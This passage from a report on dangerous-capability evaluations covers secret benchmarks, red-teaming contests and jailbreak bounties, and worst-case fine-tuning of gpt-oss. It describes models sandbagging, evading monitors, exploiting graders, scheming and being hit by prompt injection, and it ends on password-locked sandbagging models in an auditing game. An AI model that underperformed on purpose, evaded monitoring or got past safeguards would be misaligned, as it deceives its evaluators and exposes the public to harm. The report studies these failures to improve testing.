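B is the largest difference between any two models on a single task. Society's benefit is an average over tasks, so B is also the largest possible loss. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If four tasks matter equally and the developer gives them chances of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the distance is 0.05 and the loss is at most 0.2B. If the developer gives them chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the distance is 0.2 and the limit rises to 0.8B. At a distance of 0.25 the limit reaches B, which is already the largest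 possible loss, so the formula guarantees nothing.

A random draw can therefore reward ability at tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer believes they might come up. This depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. Developers know that the VCT is about virology, for instance, so they have no reason to work on chemistry to prepare for it, however well SecureBio guards the questions.

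### How repeated testing wears out a secret

The developer learns more about what the evaluator tends to ask with each round of testing. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer sees the tasks after each round. In their model, the developer starts with the right weights and holds to them as firmly as if it had seen |F| tasks, where |F| is the total number of tasks that matter. Each task it sees then moves its guess towards the evaluator's narrower selection. After t rounds of k tasks each, the loss is at most 4B·kt/(kt + |F|).

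The table below shows values calculated from this formula for |F| = 1,000. The standard errors are for pass-or-fail tasks that the model passes half the time.

| Tasks per round | Standard error | Limit after round 1 | After round 6 | After round 7 | After round 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.19B | 0.92B | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 0.04B | 0.23B | 0.26B | 0.99B |

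With 50 tasks a round, the limit exceeds B from round 7 onward, so the guarantee no longer holds. With 10 tasks a round, the guarantee holds through round 33, but the standard error is 2.2 times as large, which is too large to reliably distinguish a model that would pass 45% of all tasks from one that would pass 60%.

The exact rounds are not firm limits, because the 4 in the formula is larger than necessary. Comparing the developer's choice directly with the best model gives a factor of 2, which would extend the guarantees through rounds 19 and 99. With either factor, using a fifth as many tasks makes the secret last about five times as long.

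A round can be shorter than a year. A developer that tests several versions of a model during training could go through six rounds before releasing anything. But SecureBio's practice of reporting only overall scores reveals less than the theory assumes, while giving a developer the whole set, as with the VCT, reveals every question at once.

Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind makes memorised answers useless, but the developer still knows what kind of question to expect and can specialise in it. In the theory, the evaluator has to shift towards tasks it has neglected, which it can find through users' reports of failures or by auditing what its questions cover. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. They gave the evaluator only tasks that drew on four of the eight underlying skills. When the evaluator never corrected its selection,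 the developer's choice drifted further from the best one throughout 200 rounds. When the evaluator corrected a tenth or a fifth of its selection each round, the gap peaked and then shrank.

Renewing question sets takes work. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

They also offer a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it doesn't suit decisions about danger. The formula adds the variance of the score to a measure of how far the developer can specialise. For 1,000 tasks, with a tenth of the selection corrected each round and the same pass-or-fail noise as in the table, it gives about five tasks per round, which would mean a standard error of about 22 points. That may be a sensible compromise for a leaderboard with frequent rounds, but a single result that uncertain is not enough to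 decide on a release.

### When a low score is what the developer wants

Truong and colleagues assume throughout that the developer wants a high score, but a developer near a danger threshold would usually prefer a low one. Their theory also treats a score as the model's true performance, although in practice a score can fall while the ability remains. If removing the ability were the only way to lower the score, their argument would still work in reverse, because a developer who didn't know which hazardous tasks would come up would have to weaken the model on all of them.

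Secrecy does prevent the easiest kind of manipulation. A developer who had the 322 questions could train a model to fail exactly those and leave the rest of its virology knowledge intact, so the model would stay just as useful. Without the questions, the developer would have to suppress the whole subject, which would make a commercial model less valuable because virologists need help with these methods for legitimate work.

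But a model can refuse broadly without knowing the questions. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another private exam modelled on the VCT, covers work with viruses that are especially worrying if misused. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% and scored 64.7%. If every refusal counts as wrong, a model that refuses 90% of the questions can't score above 10%, whatever it knows.

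SecureBio therefore also calculates a score from the answered questions alone. By that measure, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both did better than GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 4 answered only a few questions, and those may have been easier than the ones it refused. Refusals are also not always complete. In SecureBio's practical tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave a partly correct answer.

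SecureBio asks developers for a helpful-only model, which avoids most of these difficulties. Its results can differ greatly from those of the launch version. One SecureBio task tests whether a model can get past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused to attempt it, while the helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had seen.

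Weak elicitation is harder to spot because there are no refusals to count. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on its exams at a very high reasoning setting. A tester who chose a lower setting would probably get a lower score on the same secret questions, and every answer would look like a real attempt. The remedy is to publish the settings, as SecureBio has committed to doing. Even then, an outside tester relies partly on the developer to learn which settings work best. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, though SecureBio kept control of its methods.

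A model doesn't need to have seen the questions to sandbag, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in tests where researchers pushed it to underperform without its monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of such evasion comes mostly from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. Secret questions remove one clue that the model is being tested, because it can't recognise them from its training data, but it may still work this out from seeing a list of difficult virology problems.

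### What a saturated test is still good for

With a top score of 54%, the VCT seems to have room left before it saturates, but the best models have already outscored every expert who took it, so comparing models with those experts is no longer informative.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers used to rely on low scores, arguing that a model which can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that once models pass the tests, developers have to show that their countermeasures work. A high VCT score means a developer has reached this point in virology and can no longer argue that the model knows too little to help. Showing that the model would enable an attack takes the kind of evidence that laboratory trials provide.

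A saturated test is also useful for detecting drops in score, which requires no headroom at the top of the scale. If one model gets 54% on the VCT and its more capable successor gets 30%, the drop is about six times its standard error. Something must have lowered the score, and the developer can look for refusals, poor settings, sandbagging or a real loss of knowledge.

Once models saturate a test, testers need harder questions to measure further growth in a capability. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide information, but a group of hard tasks still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that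 theory links to real-world risk. This suggests that a secret set can last longer if its owners retire the easy questions and keep adding difficult ones.

SecureBio's own results fit this. Its World-Class Bio test has 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge, which models answer in their own words. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about 9 points higher than GPT-5.5, while the two models' VCT scores differ by only about 2 points. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) says SecureBio's team has been moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. SecureBio also runs a public dashboard of its scores, with identical settings for each test, partly to tell when a test has saturated.

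### Good questions, misleading scores

Even carefully written questions produce misleading scores if the marking is wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults in open-source software, and a program tests each repair. Developers treated it as a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and said it had lost its value. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them the tests rejected correct repairs.

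Those 138 problems make up 27.6% of the set, so the faulty ones make up at least 16% of it. A skilled model that had never seen the problems could lose up to 16 points for correct work, while a model that remembered the original fixes would pass. Contamination raises scores and faulty marking lowers them, but here both favour memory over skill. A test of hacking ability with the same faults could rank a model that had memorised the answers above a more dangerous one.

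Tests that give a model tools can go wrong in more ways. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 records of models working on 15 benchmarks, looking for cases where the set-up allowed a shortcut and the model took it and got credit for the result. One task, for example, asked for an efficient sorting procedure whose best solution was already public. The model submitted that solution and got full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for one itself. Keeping the wording of such a task secret wouldn't help, because the answer is available elsewhere.

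The researchers found evidence of such shortcuts in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, it added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because that range covers only those cases, it isn't an estimate of how much the average score is inflated. Another language model made the initial judgements, although the researchers required evidence from the records before accepting them.

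The test set-up can change a score just as much, even when the model takes no shortcut. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. People can solve all of the environments, and the foundation does not publish the ones it uses for verified scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

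The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, since the standard harness gives no provider an advantage. If this were a dangerous-capability test, the 99.9% would matter more, because a user with access to OpenAI's features would have that capability. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold of, say, 80% could truthfully report the standard result, and keeping the environments secret would not prevent this.

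## Human red-teaming: testers who adapt

In red-teaming, people search for failures and adapt to what the system does, so nobody knows in advance exactly what the test will contain. Even when evaluators keep test questions secret or replace them regularly, they write them before the test begins. Most red-teaming tests a product's safeguards, but specialists can also probe a helpful-only model to judge how much it could help with something dangerous.

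### Why it is hard to prepare for an adaptive tester

Preparing for an adaptive tester is much harder than preparing for a list of questions, even a secret one. If the model refuses, the tester tries something else, and if an answer is vague, the tester asks for the missing detail. The developer can't train on the test beforehand, because much of it depends on how the model answers.

Repairing one failure doesn't help the developer much against testers who adapt. Suppose a product has 100 separate weaknesses, and a fixed list of attacks hits 20 of them. If the developer repairs those 20, the list finds no failures, though 80 weaknesses remain. Now suppose a human tester would need 1,000 hours on average to find any particular weakness. The tester would find a first failure in about 10 hours before the repairs and 12.5 hours after them. To double the original time, the developer would have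 to remove half of the weaknesses, which would make the product safer.

Some real weaknesses are harder to find than others, and one good repair may close several at once. But experience with actual defences supports the same conclusion. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks.

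### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, held its AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, making it the largest public competition of its kind at the time.

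Each model worked as an agent, able to act through simulated tools. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with rules for the agent, a forbidden outcome and criteria for success. In one, the forbidden outcome was disclosing another patient's medical records. New scenarios appeared every week. Testers saw the agent's reactions immediately but didn't know which model they were attacking.

An automated judge ruled on each claimed success, and testers could appeal its rulings to human experts at the government institute. Prizes totaling $171,800 gave testers an incentive to find failures, with awards for the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model.

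The testers found more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of attempts. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, in every kind of scenario the organisers had set. The organisers' table gives a higher average success rate, 12.7%, presumably because they divide by user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. The success rate was 5.7% when the tester addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when the attack came in outside material that the agent read.

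The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios after ten.

### Do more capable models resist better?

More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better in the 2025 competition, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to break. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet resist attacks marginally better and hardly helped o3-mini at all.

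Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak link between capability and resistance to attack in a follow-up competition, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science exam and attackers' success rate was −0.31. It accounts for about a tenth of the variation, and with 13 models it could easily be chance.

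Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. A developer therefore can't infer from good exam results that a model's safeguards will withstand attacks.

The follow-up also provides the clearest evidence for adaptive testing. Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 with only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have found no failures, even though live testers successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

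Testers kept succeeding against every model at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, and assuming attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 100 attempts and 99% in 1,000. Whether a test of Opus 4.5 finds a failure therefore depends largely on how long it lasts. These rates don't carry over directly to real attacks, because the testers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

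### A bounty on one set of safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, separate models that read a user's requests and the main model's answers and block harmful content. The testers' task was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They had ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the marks that a helpful-only model would typically earn.

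Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited were active. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the reported method got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and testers' own reports.

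The testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five.

Simon Willison objected on his weblog to counting only a universal jailbreak as a success. He wrote that a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because a novice would need reliable help at many steps. In their example, each step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only partly reassuring because the remaining steps in their example still yield partial information, and a patient attacker could combine several methods.

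Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Many of the answers were much less useful than their scores implied. Adaptive testers look for the weakest part of the test setup, and here that was the grader. This made the safeguards look weaker than they were. That error is safer than making them look stronger, but it also means that testers spent some of the 3,000 hours exploiting the grader instead of attacking the safeguards.

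The classifiers in this round would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Attacks are easier to resist when a safeguard refuses nearly half of all traffic, so red-teaming results mean little without the safeguard's refusal rate on harmless requests.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a demonstration with eight questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne, which helped run the event, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that two of the four used several separate methods.

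The earlier bounty had found no universal jailbreak in a similar amount of work, but the difference may be due to chance. If testers find one every 3,700 hours on average, a programme of 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two programmes used different questions and the rate is estimated from a single success.

### Hours, skill and the stopping point

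Anthropic announced another invite-only bug bounty round in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The round ended in May 2025, and a programme for the new Claude Opus 4 followed within days. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report results for four versions of the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They count a vulnerability as high-risk when a single attack method gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

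| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rate falls by almost three-quarters from the first version to the last, but the last figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the two versions were equally weak and each attempt had the same chance of success, the last version would account for at most one of their combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because a skilled tester who finds one method may quickly find others. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

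Skill can matter more than the number of attempts. In the bounty on the two-stage system, nobody found a way to make the model answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result alone would have made the system look stronger than it was.

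The time allowed matters too. Testers found one universal jailbreak for the single combined classifier, and its finder said it took 100 hours. If Anthropic had limited each tester to 80 hours, or two full-time weeks, it could have truthfully reported that nobody had found one.

A developer that runs its own programme decides who takes part and when to stop. Anthropic chose its first group partly for experience, which made the test harder, and partly for ethical judgement, which real attackers don't need. I don't see evidence that it picked weak testers, and it published enough detail for outsiders to consider whether it did. It also had outside organisations, including the UK institute and its American counterpart, test various versions. Still, a less careful developer could choose inexperienced people, give them a week, and report that nobody broke the system.

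Comparing models from different developers is also difficult because attackers may not try equally hard on each. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, when testers had already practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it. In the follow-up competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models random names for each tester so that nobody could single out a famous one. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and success rates showed no clear relation to the number of attackers. A few skilled people still disproportionately influenced the results. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% are hard to explain by uneven effort alone.

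### Experts who test capability

The competitions and bounties measured safeguards, so they don't show how much a model could do without those safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports capability and refusal separately for harmful influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

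Evaluations for biological weapons depend heavily on specialists' judgment of the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports expert red-teaming alongside automated tests and controlled trials with people. According to *Section 2*, a published summary of the card's evaluations, at least 12 experts probed the model's help with biology and assessed its uplift, the gain over what a person can achieve with ordinary tools. The median rating was 2 out of 4. The summary describes the model as a "force multiplier" that saved experts meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights.

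These findings were relevant to a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, explains that the threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, partly because the model showed poor strategic judgement, had difficulty distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones, and tended to make plans too complicated. An expert can notice such faults during a long exchange, but a multiple-choice exam would not reveal most of them because its writers have already worked out the possible answers.

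The median is an awkward summary here because it shows that at least half of the experts gave a rating of 2 or lower, but not how high the others went. If one expert got serious help with a dangerous problem, that may matter more than the others' low ratings, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The experts may also have used the scale very differently, and with so few of them, replacing one or two could change the median.

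Anthropic's decisions have since become harder. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also judged that model to be below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The outside assessment covers the next model, Mythos 5.1, and finds that most of Anthropic's conclusion rests on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May 2026. If models do well on the automated tests, the decision depends more on how the developer interprets what experts say. A developer could manipulate that interpretation without any technical work, by choosing more sceptical experts or by giving more weight to the model's mistakes than to its successes.

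### When the testers find nothing

Testers can prove that a failure exists by finding it, but if they find none, the system may be safe or they may have missed something. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines this problem for scheming, in which a model deliberately tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. Redwood is sceptical that a search for bad behaviour could ever rule out scheming.

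Redwood's argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. If an innocent model is twice as likely as a scheming one to pass the test, passing lowers the odds to 1 to 8, and the probability is still 11%. If an innocent model is 20 times as likely to pass, the odds fall to 1 to 80, and the probability to 1.2%. Redwood wants a factor of about 20 before a developer relies on the test. It thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2 but would struggle to reach 10.

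A capable schemer might behave well whenever it could be facing a test. Searching harder for bad behavior doesn't solve the problem, because a determined enough search can make almost any current model misbehave, including one with no hidden aim. The developer then has to decide whether the model misbehaved because of a hidden aim or because it was confused. Redwood expects developers to want all the evidence before deciding how to interpret it, which would let them reach the conclusion they prefer without clearly breaking their own policy. They could also train the model on the alarming examples and run the test again.

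Redwood's argument is about hidden aims, but it also applies to hidden ability. A model that can recognise a virology exam and deliberately do badly can also give a virologist poor advice. The virologist may catch this by returning to a subject from another direction and noticing that the answers are inconsistent. But honest models also make inexplicable mistakes, so it's hard to tell a deliberate error from an ordinary one. Testers who adapt make a developer's preparation less effective, but they help much less against a model that adapts to them.

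Redwood still sees some value in red-teaming, because a careless schemer might give itself away, and that would be strong evidence. It advises using red-teaming as one measure among several and putting more effort into precautions that would work even if the model were scheming.

### Human judgement on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, also relies on human judges, but developers have still found ways to raise their models' rankings without improving the models as much. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Visitors bring new requests every day, so there is no fixed list to memorise.

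*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, and they disclose this. The paper found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above their true level. This is the selection effect from the example of twenty candidates.

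Developers could also learn from the visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers see this as a sign of adaptation to the site, though some of the gain may reflect better answers in general.

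For a dangerous-capability test, the developer could use the same selection in the opposite direction by commissioning five small red teams and publishing only the report of the one that found least. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every result, including those for private versions, and cap how many private versions are allowed, for example at three at a time. Both rules would work equally well for red-teaming.

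### What protects an adaptive test

Chatbot Arena and Gray Swan's competitions both let the public send new requests to models whose names they can't see. But visitors to Chatbot Arena gain nothing by exposing a weakness, and most have no reason to pursue one after a single odd answer. Gray Swan paid people to pursue weaknesses. Anthropic added cash prizes to its public demonstration on the third day. The only complete successes came in the last two days, though by then the testers had also had more time to learn.

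Testers' ability to adapt protects a test only while they are doing the testing. After the follow-up competition, Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 successful attacks into a benchmark and gave participating developers the attacks on their own models. This helps the developers fix their models, but it also lets them train on part of the benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark for this kind of attack. A new competition would be better evidence, because testers could look for weaknesses that the fixes had missed. Dziemian and colleagues planned to hold one every quarter with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

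Even when testers adapt and compete for prizes, a developer can still hire a weak team or end the test early. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the testers, decide when they have done enough and publish what they find, which depends partly on the rules on outside testing. In the 2025 competition, testers who disagreed with the automated judge could appeal to government experts, so the developers did not have the final say on what counted as a failure.

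Outsiders also need to know how much testing took place. Anthropic's report that nobody found a universal jailbreak is informative because it comes with an estimate that testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. If testers need 3,700 hours on average to find one, as in the public demonstration, they will find nothing in 99% of 40-hour tests.

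## Fine-tuning a model to show its worst

Red-teamers test a model as its developer built it, but if the developer publishes the model's parameters, users can retrain it into something the test didn't cover. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how capable a determined user could make it.

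### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they applied OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

OpenAI trained away a model's refusals, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. It also trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking. It kept the hardest hacking challenges out of training to use as the final test, and it blocked websites that held solutions. OpenAI kept the resulting models private.

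They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI offers only through its own servers and had judged to be below its High level. If gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. They also tested three models that people could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to see how much gpt-oss would add to what was available.

In biology, the training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored about zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored higher than the experts' score of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although part of the training targeted this skill. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on the rest of OpenAI's biology tests. On four of SecureBio's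 exams, including the VCT, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Scores on the hardest challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On a set of small simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The browser didn't help much either. The retrained model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and what it found there helped only 4% of the time. The model usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

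Wallace and colleagues then tried three other ways of raising the hacking score, and none added more than four points. They also estimated, by extrapolation, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the hardest set through repetition alone. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would be hard to make unnoticed on someone else's live system.

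According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either area even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

### How far the results support the release

OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss, so its comparison with other open models is stricter on gpt-oss. If similar training would also raise the other models' scores, gpt-oss adds less to the existing danger than the comparison suggests.

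The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. By July 2025 OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so that level was not far off.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang gave OpenAI feedback on the study. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several reasons a real attacker might get further than they did. Their training data was small and left out some skills, such as finding undisclosed flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have improved hacking results with more elaborate ones. An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

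OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not quickly gain much by putting the data back. But halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than the filtering O'Brien and colleagues used, and a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it.

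They also warn against looking only at what each release adds. Suppose every new open model scores 4 points higher than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say its own model added little, but after five releases the best open model has gained 20 points and may have crossed a threshold.

### Effort that raises the score

In the earlier cases, much of what a developer does to a model, such as refusal training and unlearning, lowers its danger score. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer uses its skill and money to raise the score. A low score after a serious attempt to raise it is much stronger evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities than a low score from the finished product.

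The developer may still want a low score, and it decides how hard to try. A company could retrain its model for an afternoon on poor data and report that the score barely moved. Worst-case fine-tuning therefore protects against gaming only if outsiders can judge the effort. Developers can help by publishing how the score changed during training. If it was still rising when training stopped, a longer run would probably have raised it further.

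It also helps to show that the training can uncover hidden ability when it exists. In biology, OpenAI's training took the model from refusing almost every question on one test to outscoring experts, so it clearly overcame the refusals. The hacking tests don't provide this check, because the original model never refused them. The small gain on those tests could mean that the model had little hidden ability, or that the training failed to bring it out. The failure of several different methods makes the first explanation more likely, though they all used OpenAI's simple tools.

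### Models with a password

Worst-case fine-tuning might also defeat sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Nobody knows a real model's true ability, so researchers can't tell whether a method has recovered all of it. They therefore study models built to sandbag.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the usual design in 2024. They trained password-locked models, which do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a particular string of text. The researchers who made the lock can use the password to measure the model's real ability. Someone else then tries to recover that performance without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning reliably brings the ability back, according to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026).

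There is good reason to expect supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, to reveal what a model can do even if it is deliberately answering wrongly. Each training step makes the correct answer more likely, whatever caused the model to give a wrong one. To resist, the model would have to foresee how each step would change it and prevent that change, which looks far harder than giving a wrong answer on purpose.

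Reinforcement learning offers less assurance, because it rewards only answers the model produces itself. Suppose a sandbagging model gives a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 9.5%. Training would then usually have no correct answer to reward, and the model would keep failing, a problem researchers call exploration hacking.

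### An auditing game with ten models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which of their models had a lock, but an outside tester would not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could find the sandbagging models in a mixed group. One team built the models, and another had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

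The builders and testers played a practice game with five models and a harder one with five others. In the practice game, the testers caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its answers and made no false accusations. The builders had made little effort to fool them.

For the second game, the builders made two sandbaggers from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained Cedar to imitate a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters on a broad range of tasks, and Oak to underperform only on hacking challenges. Oak's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools, which few testers would think to vary.

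The other three models were honest, but the builders gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was the 8-billion-parameter model with inactive layers added to make it look larger.

The testers first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity without training them, then 80 person-hours in which training was allowed. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

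| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

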